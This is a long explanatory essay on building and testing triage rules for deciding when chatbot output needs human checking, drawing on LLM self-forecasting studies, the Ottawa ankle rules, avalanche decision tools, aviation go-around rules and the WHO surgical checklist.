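A chatbot's output doesn't come with a score like the one a radiologist gets, but a user can ask the chatbot how likely it is to do a task correctly. If these estimates were accurate enough, a workflow could send the tasks it would probably get wrong to a person before anyone wasted time trying them with the chatbot.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their chance of success before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model succeeded less often than it forecast. Most still tended to give higher forecasts to the tasks they then solved than to those they failed. Larger and newer models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve from one to the next.

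Overconfidence is easier to correct than a failure to distinguish tasks the model is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model forecasts a 95% chance of success on tasks that it gets right 80% of the time, and 85% on tasks that it gets right half the time. Both forecasts are too high, but someone who has kept records can send every task with a forecast below 90% to a person. If the model forecasts 95% for both groups, no cut-off will separate them.

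In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming jobs, one after another. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and each model was able to do half of the jobs. The models saw the results of the jobs they had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Models that made more money did so mainly by declining more jobs, not by getting better at telling which ones they could do. Like people who receive a general warning, they changed their response bias much more than their discrimination.

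Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better once they have started work. They asked for a new forecast after each step of 499 longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others. A workflow that asks an AI agent halfway through a task whether it will succeed could therefore get a more misleading answer than one that asks at the start.

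The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year old. The first two experiments also prevented models from reasoning before forecasting, since they might have solved the task first. Current models may be better forecasters, particularly if the trend in the Claude models has continued.

Another approach is to have separate software predict when the AI will fail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses two self-driving cars to explain why such predictions matter. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, while the other fails less often but at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night.

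Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple programs to predict, from the text of an exam question, whether a given language model would answer it correctly. Across 41 models, most of these programs did little better than chance. The researchers also measured how many questions a user could leave to a model while keeping accuracy above a chosen level. With the best combinations of program and model, a user could leave a good share of the questions to the model at 80% accuracy. That share dropped sharply at 90% and was close to zero above 95%. The predictions were even worse on a different set of questions from those used in training.

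The best model in that test, a version of GPT-4o, was right only about 75% of the time, so reaching 95% would have required excellent predictions. A current model might exceed 95% on the same questions without any filter. But a user who could count on 95% would soon want 99%, and would again need a way to find the few questions the model gets wrong.

### From yes-or-no answers to written text

Most of these rules were tested on questions with a few possible answers. A chatbot's summary of a contract will never match the office worker's own summary word for word, so someone has to decide whether the two agree. That requires judging the AI's output, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

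The contracts department could avoid this by comparing short answers instead of whole summaries. Before seeing the chatbot's answers, the worker would read the contract and fill in a form with the notice period in days, whether there is an indemnity, and the limit on liability. The chatbot would fill in the same form, and a colleague would check the contract wherever the two forms differed.

On some of these questions, agreement would mean more than it does on a yes-or-no question, because two careless readers can easily both say "yes" but are unlikely to both arrive at 90 days by accident. The colleague might find a third answer, leaving no majority. That matters less here than in a diagnosis, because someone can settle the question by checking the contract.

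The form, like a fixed list of clauses, catches omissions but covers only what its author thought to ask. It does not help with a condolence note or a project plan, where two good answers may have nothing in common. A second person can say which version of such work is better, but it is unclear what agreement between a person and an AI means.

Using another chatbot as the tiebreaker would be cheaper than using a colleague, but it would help only if the two systems made different mistakes. An organisation would have to test that on its own contracts.

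Routing by score is possible only if every output has a score and there are enough known results to choose a cut-off. In screening, every mammogram gets a score, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose similar routing for language models. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence in the answer is low, and a human expert handles the question if the system is still too uncertain. They need about 100 questions with known answers to turn a model's raw confidence into a usable probability, and they assume that every answer is simply right or wrong.

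Neither condition is easy to meet with contract summaries. If the chatbot fails on 10% of contracts, 100 audited summaries would contain about ten failures, which is not many for setting a cut-off. If it fails on 1%, the chance that the 100 would contain no failures is more than one in three. A single score for the whole summary also wouldn't show which clause to look at, so the worker would need a separate score for each answer on the form.

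The department could borrow MASAI's division of labour even without a reliable score. One person would check every summary against the contract, using the form, and a second would repeat the check when a mistake would be especially expensive. The department usually knows in advance what the contract is worth and what the penalty would be for wrongly terminating it. These amounts show where a second reader would prevent the most harm, though they don't predict where the chatbot will fail.

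## How clinical decision rules are built and tested

Emergency doctors often have to sort patients without a risk score like MASAI's. For many common complaints, they use a few questions that fit on a pocket card. These cards look a lot like the charts for AI use, but researchers have tested some on thousands of patients. For example, they tested the Ottawa ankle rules at every stage from the first data to everyday use.

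The rules tell a doctor which patients with an injured ankle need an X-ray. Only about 15% of these patients have a fracture that matters, according to Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, but doctors used to X-ray nearly all of them. Under the rules, a patient needs an ankle X-ray only if she has pain near the malleoli (the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and at least one of the following:

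- tenderness when the doctor presses on the back edge or tip of the outer malleolus
- the same tenderness on the inner malleolus
- inability to put weight on the foot both right after the injury and in the emergency department, where she has to manage four steps.

A companion rule for the middle of the foot works the same way but uses tenderness over two other bones. A patient who meets none of the criteria goes home without an X-ray.

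### From 32 signs to a short list

*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) describes the derivation, the stage of building a rule from data. Ian Stiell, a Canadian emergency doctor, and his colleagues began with 32 signs that might indicate a fracture. Doctors at two university hospitals recorded all 32 for 155 adults in a pilot and 750 in the main study. They filled in the form before the X-ray so that the result couldn't influence their findings.

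The researchers then used a statistic called kappa to measure how well doctors agreed on each sign. Kappa is 0 when doctors agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A sign that two doctors read differently is of little use in a rule, even if it predicts fractures well for one of them. The researchers also tested which signs were associated with fractures, and used software to split the patients repeatedly by whichever sign best separated fractures from sprains.

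The X-ray was the reference standard. The researchers counted only significant fractures, which in their later trial meant those with fragments more than three millimetres wide, so overlooking a tiny chip of bone didn't count as a miss.

The first version of the ankle rule flagged all 70 significant fractures and had a specificity of 40.1%, enough to avoid 36% of the X-rays. It also required an X-ray for anyone aged 55 or over with pain near the malleoli, a criterion the researchers later dropped.

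A perfect score on the data that produced the rule is weak evidence that it will work on new patients. With 32 signs to choose from, a combination may catch all 70 fractures in that data partly by chance. Even a rule that caught 70 out of 70 fractures in new patients could miss about 4% in the long run.

### Testing on new patients

Validation checks whether the rule still works on patients whose data were not used to build it. In *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), doctors applied the original rules to 1,032 new patients at two hospitals. The rules identified all 121 ankle fractures but missed one of 49 midfoot fractures. Doctors agreed only moderately on what the ankle rule required, with a kappa of 0.56 measured in 116 patients.

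The researchers used these results to refine the rules, then tested the refined rules on another 453 patients. They caught all 50 ankle fractures and all 19 foot fractures. Without this second test, the refined rules would have had the same weakness as the first version, because their good score would have come from the data used to develop them. With only 50 ankle fractures, the confidence interval for the share caught still extended down to 93%.

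Yazdani and colleagues got much the same result in Tehran, where the rules caught all 37 fractures among 200 patients, with a specificity of 40.5%. Pooled results vary more. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022) combined 15 studies covering 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. An earlier review by Beckenkamp and colleagues, which they cite, put sensitivity at 99.4%.

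Three of the 15 studies account for 116 of the 130 missed fractures in the pooled data. One used modified criteria and counted fractures of the long bones of the foot, which the ankle rule was never meant to find. Another was an audit of X-ray referrals, which may not have recorded all the symptoms, and the third took place in a US Army clinic in South Korea. In the other 12 studies, the rules missed 1.4% of fractures, compared with 9% across all 15. A true miss rate of 9% would be reason for doctors to stop using the rules. One retrospective study also accounts for much of the low specificity, because the rules cleared only 50 of its 2,231 patients without a fracture. Leaving it out raises specificity from 25% to 37%.

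Most of the missed fractures come from the study that tested a different rule against a different outcome. Bad results alone would be a doubtful reason to exclude it, and so would the fact that its patients were soldiers. But anyone who pools tests of a decision aid has to check that they all used the same criteria and counted the same failures.

### Use in ordinary hospitals

The last stage is to measure a rule's impact, because an accurate rule may change nothing. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) compared a year before and a year after eight Canadian hospitals adopted the rules. More than 200 doctors got a one-hour lecture, handouts and pocket cards, but could still order any X-ray they wanted. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% of 6,288 patients to 60.9% of 6,489, and it fell at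 every hospital.

To look for missed fractures, the researchers telephoned about 2,000 patients who had gone home without a diagnosed fracture. Ten turned out to have one. They were seven of the 1,301 patients who hadn't had an X-ray and three of the 732 who had. The doctor had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases without an X-ray. All ten patients healed without lasting harm.

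The trial wasn't randomized, so something else could have reduced X-rays over the same period, though that is unlikely given a fall of 22 percentage points across eight quite different hospitals. The researchers also had no follow-up data from the year before the rules were introduced, so they couldn't compare missed fractures before and after. They could only compare patients who had an X-ray with those who didn't.

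The trial tested the rules in combination with doctors who could overrule them. Six of the 1,090 important fractures were in patients who would not have been X-rayed under the rules. Doctors found these fractures because they ordered X-rays anyway, usually because of severe swelling.

Other accurate rules have failed at this stage. Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, describes a chest-pain protocol built from nine clinical findings and two from the electrocardiogram (ECG). When researchers studied its use in practice, admissions, costs and lengths of stay hardly changed. Even the ankle rules don't always reduce the number of X-rays. Gomes and colleagues cite a review that found no significant change in doctors' behaviour and suggested this was because X-rays were too easy to get and doctors feared lawsuits.

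### Why the rules tolerate so many false alarms

The ankle rules have a specificity of about 40%, so they send most people with a sprain for an X-ray they don't need. This is because meeting any one of the criteria is enough to call for an X-ray. *Ottawa Ankle Rules*, a 2025 validation in 144 children and adolescents, gives figures for several criteria separately.

| Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity |
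|---|---|---|
| Tenderness on the inner malleolus | 10.3% | 93.0% |
| Tenderness on the outer malleolus | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal (outer edge of the foot) | 17.2% | 97.4% |
| Unable to walk four steps | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| At least one Ottawa criterion | 100% | 54.8% |

Every criterion on its own misses fractures. Each one added catches some that the others miss, and brings its own false alarms with it.

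Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fracture does. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. A rule with 100% sensitivity and 40% specificity spares 340 patients an unnecessary X-ray and misses no fractures. A rule with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity spares 680 but misses 15 fractures. The second rule is better only if a missed fracture does less harm than about 23 unnecessary X-rays. Few doctors would accept that trade, since an X-ray is cheap and a patient with an untreated fracture may sue.

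A rule's effect also depends on what people did before. The first of these rules flags 66% of patients, which is an improvement on X-raying 83%. At a hospital that already X-rayed only half its patients, the same rule would add X-rays. Rule-out tools suit settings where people routinely take the cautious option and want permission to stop. In an office where everyone already uses a chatbot for everything, people don't routinely take the cautious option, so a chart that flagged two thirds of tasks would create a lot of new work.

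A rule made sensitive enough to catch every case can end up ruling out few patients. In *Evaluating possible acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, a study of chest pain in general practice, one candidate rule missed no cases of acute coronary syndrome, but it referred 81.6% of patients, more than twice as many as the GPs did.

### The general standards

In 1999 Stiell and the statistician George Wells set out the method in *Methodologic standards for the development of clinical decision rules in emergency medicine*. The first step is to ask whether a rule is needed, which depends on how common the problem is and how much doctors' practice varies. Researchers then derive the rule, validate it and measure its impact, before examining its cost and working to get doctors to adopt it. During derivation, Stiell and Wells want the doctors who examine patients not to know the outcome, and the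 people who judge the outcome not to know the examination findings, because knowing one can bias the assessment of the other.

McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues (2000) turned the stages into four levels of evidence in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*.

| Level | Evidence for the rule | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Derived from data, but not tested on new patients as they arrive | Not yet |
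| 3 | Tested on new patients in one narrow group | With caution, on similar patients |
| 2 | Accurate in one large, varied study or in several different settings | With confidence in its accuracy |
| 1 | Accurate in a different population, and an impact study shows that it changes decisions for the better | With confidence that it helps |

The Ottawa ankle rules are at level 1. Tiulkanov's flowchart and the Canadian government's list don't reach level 4, because no one has reported deriving them from data.

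The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, whether they use ordinary regression or machine learning. It covers, among other things, who the patients were, how the researchers defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed. A study can report every item even if its model is useless, but readers could then tell that from the report.

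### Three questions about chest pain

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree made up of a few yes-or-no questions, answered in order, with a possible stopping point after each one. Tiulkanov's flowchart has this shape. A much-cited medical example came from a failed trial.

In the mid-1980s, trainee doctors at a small rural hospital sent 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, although only 22% had had a heart attack. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) describes an attempt to lower this rate with cards that converted seven findings into a probability of heart disease. The trainees had the cards on alternate weeks for a year. They sent 57% of patients to the unit in weeks with the cards and 53% in weeks without them.

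So the cards made no difference, but both figures were far below 90%. The fall came before the trial, after Green described the instrument at a departmental conference. Green and Mehr think the trainees had learned which findings mattered. In interviews afterwards, the trainees could name the findings but couldn't remember the probabilities.

To show that a doctor could match the instrument without doing any sums, Green and Mehr wrote down a simple rule:

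1. Does the ECG show a certain kind of change (in the "ST segment")? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, an ordinary monitored bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of the other findings, such as a previous heart attack? If so, choose the unit, and otherwise the ordinary bed.

Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, give the counts for the 89 patients in the trial year. The three-question tree sends 50 to the unit, including all 15 who had a heart attack, and 39 to an ordinary bed, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 53%.

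The trainees sent 48 patients to the unit, and 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks were there from the start, so the tree's advantage was only about two patients. With so few heart attacks, a rule that misses nearly one in five on average could still catch all 15 by chance. Green and Mehr wrote the rule after the fact, as an illustration, and did not test it on new patients, which puts it at level 4 at best by McGinn's standards.

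Later accounts make stronger claims for the tree. *The power of simplicity* (Raab and Gigerenzer, 2015) says that the two researchers put the tree into use, that it beat both the instrument and the doctors, and that doctors still use it. The 1997 article reports only that the tree performed as well as the instrument and the trainees, and does not report any use on patients.

The better argument for short rules is that they are less prone to overfitting. A model with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in one sample along with the real ones, and then do worse on new patients. A tree with three questions has little to adjust. Hoffrage and colleagues compared simple trees with logistic regression, the usual way of weighting many signs to get a probability, on 11 medical data sets. When both learned from 90% of the data, regression was right 79% of the time and the best simple tree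 74%. With half the data, regression's accuracy fell by one point and the tree's did not fall. With 15% of the data, the tree was more accurate than regression.

Short rules therefore lose some accuracy when data are plentiful and gain some when data are scarce. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* (2022) similarly found that short trees predicted confusion after surgery almost as well as regression when given information from before the operation, and better than regression when given information from afterwards.

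This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a chart from a few hundred audited chatbot outputs, but it doesn't justify choosing the chart's questions by intuition. Green and Mehr point out that using the right findings matters a great deal, while how a doctor combines them matters little. The instrument's seven findings were chosen from 57 candidates.

### Against the doctor's own judgement

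Doctors without a decision rule still use their own judgement, so a rule ought to do better than that judgement. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) investigated how often researchers check this. According to the abstract reprinted in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017), they reviewed 18 years of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found 171 studies of decision aids, ranging from single laboratory tests to formal rules. Only 15 of the 131 prospective studies compared the aid with doctors' unaided judgement. Six publications elsewhere brought the number of comparisons to 21, and the aid was better in two of them. Morgenstern (2023) reports in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* that judgement was better in 29% and the result was equal or mixed in 46%.

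*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* likewise concluded that rules are rarely superior. No rule in its comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more people, and usually a rule that did better on one did worse on the other. In the chest-pain study in general practice, for example, one rule, which required an ECG and a blood test for every patient, halved the GPs' rate of missed cases, a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, but raised unnecessary referrals by 13.9 points. Newer technology hasn't obviously changed this. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device* (2026), computer models set to catch every case raised false alarms for 53% to 58% of the other patients, compared with 46% for clinicians. With a sample of 88, that difference could be due to chance.

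This is the most serious objection to decision rules, and most rule-makers have no answer to it because they never compared their rules with doctors' unaided judgment. The comparison wouldn't be hard to make, since doctors could write down their own estimates before seeing the rule's result. A 2008 protocol for a chest-pain rule, *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage*, lists measuring doctors' accuracy without the rule as one of its aims.

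But a rule that performs only as well as clinicians' judgement isn't always a failure. Judgement can also be poor, in which case neither is much use. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 emergency patients in which clinicians' impressions scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These studies also compare the rule with the doctor's judgement, when in practice she would have both.

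Doctors may also order X-rays for ankles they are fairly sure are only sprained, in case they are wrong or the patient complains. If so, the ankle rules could have reduced X-rays by giving doctors a respectable reason to skip them, without adding to what they knew about the ankle. A chart for AI use might help a nervous employee in the same way. If a colleague's hunches about the chatbot are wrong, the chart would help only if its classes are better than those hunches.

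### Rules that stop working

The San Francisco Syncope Rule is meant to identify which patients who have fainted are at risk of a serious outcome in the next few days. It flags anyone with a history of heart failure, a low red blood cell level, an abnormal ECG, shortness of breath or low blood pressure. In *Derivation of the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, Quinn, Stiell and colleagues (2004) built the rule from 684 visits, and it caught 96% of the serious outcomes. In *Failure to validate the San Francisco Syncope Rule*, Birnbaum and colleagues (2008) tested it on 713 patients at another hospital, and it caught 74%, missing 16 of 61.

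Stiell and Wells both helped develop the fainting rule, so ignorance of the method can't be the explanation. The ECG criterion may be part of the reason, because doctors disagree more about what counts as an abnormal ECG than about whether a patient can take four steps. Patients who come to hospital after fainting may also differ more from one city to the next than patients with twisted ankles.

A rule can also become less accurate over time in the place where it was built. A risk model is well calibrated if, out of 100 patients whom it gives a 10% risk, about ten have the event. As the patients, the treatments or the hospital's records change, the predicted risks drift away from the real ones. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) measured this drift in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built several models from one year of admissions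 to US veterans' hospitals and applied them to admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated that risk as kidney injuries became less common.

Calibration drift is hard to notice when a rule still ranks patients well. A hospital that checked only whether high-risk patients did worse than low-risk ones would find no problem, even as its fixed cut-off flagged more and more people who didn't need attention. Similarly, the triage rule in the contract example stopped being worth following when the chatbot's failure rate fell from 10% to 1%.

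### What generative AI has in common with ankles

Stiell and his colleagues had some advantages that came with the subject.

| What made testing possible | Ankle fractures | Tasks for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable condition | Ankles break much as they did in 1992 | One update can halve a model's error rate |
| A clear reference standard | An X-ray, or a telephone call ten days later | The contract itself, for a notice period; nothing comparable for a condolence note |
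| Observable criteria | Tenderness at a named spot, four steps | "Does it include a picture?" qualifies, but "Can you verify it?" doesn't |
| Enough failures to count | About 15 in 100 patients | Perhaps one in 100 tasks with a good model |

The makers of a rule about generative AI can choose observable criteria. Two colleagues should mostly agree on the type of clause, whether there is a picture, and whether there is a source to check against. Questions about expertise and responsibility are harder to use because the answers depend on users' opinions of themselves.

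Only some kinds of work have a reference standard. Anyone with the contract can check whether the notice period is 90 days, which is easier than diagnosing a fracture, where a doctor needs an X-ray to see whether the bone is broken. A project plan or a condolence note can't be checked this way, so a researcher would have to score the rule against personal taste.

Testing takes a lot of work when failures are rare, but it is possible. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 70 failures, the number of fractures Stiell had for the first ankle rule, would take about 7,000 tasks, and someone would have to judge the output of each. A large company's staff might give a chatbot that many tasks in a week, though judging them all would take far longer.

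Above all, generative AI lacks stability. The results from the eight hospitals came three years after the first publication on the ankle rules, and ankles had not changed in that time. A team that spent three years on a rule for a chatbot would end up with a rule that was accurate for a model nobody used any more.

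## What aviation, surgery and avalanche safety show about following rules

Researchers tested the Ottawa ankle rules on patients with sprains as well as patients with fractures, and counted how many X-rays doctors still ordered once they had the rules. Safety rules outside emergency medicine have seldom been tested in both ways. Avalanche researchers have mostly tested their rules on past accidents, which can't show how many safe trips the rules would have forbidden. Airlines know that pilots hardly ever follow one of their clearest rules, and surgeons disagree about whether a checklist that seemed to halve deaths works at all.

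### Counting clues on a snow slope

Avalanches killed 29 people in Canada in the winter of 2002–03. A review for Parks Canada then recommended a Canadian version of the pocket tools that skiers were starting to use in Europe. These tools are triage rules for deciding, from a few observations, whether to cross a slope.

The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter devised an avalanche safety rule called the reduction method. The version for beginners uses only the steepness of the slope and the public avalanche danger rating, which runs from 1 (low) to 5 (extreme).

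| Danger rating | Slopes to avoid |
|---|---|
| 2 (moderate) | 40° or steeper |
| 3 (considerable) | 35° or steeper |
| 4 (high) | 30° or steeper |
| 5 (extreme) | All |

The Obvious Clues Method, which Ian McCammon developed from US accident records, counts yes answers to seven questions:

- Have slab avalanches occurred in the area in the last 48 hours?
- Has snow, wind or rain added a significant load in that time?
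- Is this an obvious avalanche path or starting zone?
- Would gullies, trees or cliffs make being caught worse?
- Is the danger rating considerable or higher?
- Does the snow show signs of instability, such as cracking or hollow sounds?
- Has sun, rain or warm air recently melted the surface?

With up to two clues, the skier can go ahead with normal caution. Three or four clues call for extra caution, and crossing is not recommended with five or more. The Canadian Avalanche Association printed this method in 2006 on a card called the Avaluator.

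McCammon and Hägeli (2007), in *An evaluation of rule-based decision tools for travel in avalanche terrain*, applied five such tools to 751 past accidents in the United States. They calculated that obeying the tools would have prevented 60% to 92% of the accidents. The percentages were not detectably different for victims with avalanche training, who had apparently gone ahead despite similar warnings. Most of the tools did worse when the official danger was low or moderate. An earlier paper, *Comparing Avalanche Decision Frameworks Using Accident Data from the United States* (McCammon and Hägeli, 2004), found that about a fifth of accidents happen in those conditions.

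A tool that ruled out all terrain would prevent every accident, so the 2007 evaluation also scored "mobility", meaning how much terrain each tool leaves open. McCammon and Hägeli based this score on slope angles. Obvious Clues and another tool, the NivoTest, left skiers more freedom in woods beside dangerous slopes. In a simulation of many users with different priorities, Obvious Clues, a simple checklist, most often gave the best balance of safety, mobility and ease of use. McCammon had devised that checklist himself.

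### What accidents alone can't show

Accident records can show a tool's sensitivity but not its specificity, because they don't include trips without accidents. Mobility, or how much terrain a tool leaves open to travel, is a poor substitute for specificity, because a tool can score lower for ruling out steep slopes that nobody wants to ski.

The psychologist Bob Uttl and two colleagues made this point with a tool in which the skier tosses seven coins and stays off the slope if more than four land heads. That happens 23% of the time, so the coins "prevent" 23% of accidents by cancelling 23% of all trips. According to *Avalanche Accident Risk Reduction Tools in a North American Context* (Uttl, McDouall and colleagues, 2012), the coins prevented as many accidents as Obvious Clues did.

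That comparison depends on a much lower estimate for Obvious Clues than the one on the Avaluator card. According to the card, staying off slopes with five or more clues would have prevented 77% of accidents. Uttl's group got 18% when they tried to reproduce the figure from US accident records, according to *Evaluating the Avaluator Avalanche Accident Prevention Card 2.0* (Uttl, McDouall and Mitchell, 2012).

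The figures differ because the researchers treated accident reports that don't mention a clue differently. McCammon and Hägeli dropped every report with missing information, which left 252 of the 751 accidents for Obvious Clues and only 115 for the NivoTest. Uttl's group counted an unmentioned clue as absent. They had some evidence for this, since outside records were available for three of the seven clues, and witnesses are far more likely to mention something that was there than something that wasn't. Another researcher, Gauthier, thought nobody could know what a missing clue meant. He put the true figure for Canadian accidents somewhere between 21% and 80%, depending on what one assumes about the missing clues. Uttl's group are harsh critics and their figure may be too low, but Gauthier's range is too wide to justify printing 77% on a card.

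Munter's rule for beginners did much better in the reanalysis. It would have prevented 75% of the accidents, after Uttl and colleagues filled in unreported slope angles at random from the reported ones. But they add that in Canada the rule would keep people out of avalanche terrain for most of the winter. If "most" means three days in four, staying home on a random three days in four would prevent just as many accidents.

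The publisher eventually told avalanche instructors to have students ignore the percentages, and in 2010 it released a new card without them. Uttl and colleagues also report that accidents in Canada rose after the first card appeared. This is weak evidence against the card, because more people may have been skiing.

Judging these tools properly would require records of ordinary trips, which GPS tracking has begun to provide, at least for professionals. Sykes (2025), in *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding*, used ski guides' GPS tracks to build tools for choosing terrain. The tracks show which slopes experts consider acceptable on a given day, which makes them a much better starting point than accident records. They can't show whether the slopes the guides avoided would have been safe, and guides may choose differently from amateurs.

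A university could easily repeat the avalanche researchers' mistake by collecting 50 notorious chatbot blunders and counting how many a flowchart would have flagged. Tiulkanov's flowchart would score very well, because a false answer becomes notorious only if it mattered whether it was true, and the flowchart never clears such a task without a check. It would also flag nearly every routine summary that turned out fine, but the collection doesn't include those. The collection also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which may be a different kind of error.

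Missing details would also be a problem in accounts of mistakes made with chatbots. An account will probably mention that the user was in a hurry or outside her field, because that helps explain the mistake, but few people would record that a user had plenty of time and knew the subject well. A chart built from such accounts could include warning signs that are just as common when the chatbot is right.

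### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines have the record of ordinary cases that avalanche researchers lack, and they have a simple rule about landing. By a set height, the aircraft must be "stabilised", with its speed, rate of descent, flight path and landing settings all within limits. If it isn't, the pilot must "go around", or climb away and try again. Premium on Safety (2020) puts the usual heights for this check, called gates, at 1,000 and 500 feet above the ground.

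About 96% of landing approaches are stable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Pilots abandon the landing and go around in only about 3% of the rest. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are unstable, and pilots abandon about 120 of those and continue with about 3,880.

The rule does identify riskier approaches. Aviation Week's *Checklist* describes a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway), in which just over half followed a fully stable approach. Stable approaches make up 96% of the total, so the other 4% account for nearly half of the excursions. That makes an unstable approach roughly 20 times as likely as a stable one to end with the aircraft off the runway, though the ratio is only approximate because the figures may not cover the same years.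 Accident records alone would not allow even a rough ratio like this for an avalanche tool.

The same study found that going around could have prevented 83% of the excursions. This is more than the share that followed an unstable approach, because a landing can also go wrong after the last gate, when crews can still abandon it. Like the figures for avalanche tools, the 83% applies only if everyone follows the rule, and hardly any pilots do.

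*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) treats pilots' decisions to continue unstable approaches as a question of psychology, but the rarity of bad outcomes probably explains a good deal. A pilot who makes 250 landings a year would have about ten unstable approaches and, at the average rate, would go around once every three years or so. Nearly all the unstable approaches she continues would end in an ordinary landing, so the rule to go around would seem to her almost always wrong, even though the danger is real.

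McCammon, who once hoped that a list of clues would keep skiers off dangerous slopes, now looks at accidents in a similar way. In *Beyond better decision making*, McCammon (2025) suggests asking why an action made sense at the time, because "Why didn't they make a better decision?" may be the wrong question. He draws on theories of "drift", in which rising goals and pressure to be efficient gradually push people towards the limits of safety. This argument has not yet been tested, but it fits the pilots' behaviour, since each unstable approach that ends well makes the next one easier to continue.

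People seem more likely to ignore a rule when its warnings often prove unnecessary and following them causes a lot of trouble. How often the rule gives a warning seems to matter less, since pilots ignore the landing rule even though it forbids landing only 4% of the time. A triage rule for AI could easily have a higher share of false alarms and cause more trouble. In the earlier example of a chatbot that fails on 1% of tasks, 198 of the rule's 205 flags were false alarms. An office worker who ignored every flag would be right 97% of the time, and she would save nearly an hour on each false alarm that told her to do the task by hand.

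The Foundation's report proposed adding a final gate at 300 feet, low enough that many crews would have corrected the approach by then but high enough that most aircraft could still climb away safely. A contracts department could similarly flag fewer things and choose them better. A warning on the indemnity clause alone, backed by an audit showing that the chatbot often gets indemnities wrong, would interrupt people less than a warning on every contract and give them more reason to believe it.

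### A checklist in the operating room

The surgical safety checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO) applies the same checks to every operation instead of sorting operations into safe and unsafe ones. The team confirms a total of 19 points aloud during three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The points include the patient's identity, known allergies, whether antibiotics were given on time, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

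Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals started using it and 3,955 afterwards. The results were so striking that thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

Hospitals across Ontario then adopted surgical checklists at about the same time, after the government decided to publish each hospital's compliance. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations before the change with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals.

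| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. For deaths, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

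The two results on deaths differ less than they seem to. Most of the fall in the first study came from hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. The results on complications are harder to reconcile, because complications fell clearly in the rich countries too, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which miss some complications, so they may have hidden an improvement.

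It is also unclear what the checklist changed in the first study. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%. But one hospital was already performing all six for 94% of its patients. That figure stayed the same but complications at the hospital fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so the six steps can't explain the drop. Better teamwork might explain it, since the checklist also introduced briefings that nobody measured. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, although results were no better when an observer was in the room.

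### The checklist or the way hospitals introduced it

In 2019, David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*

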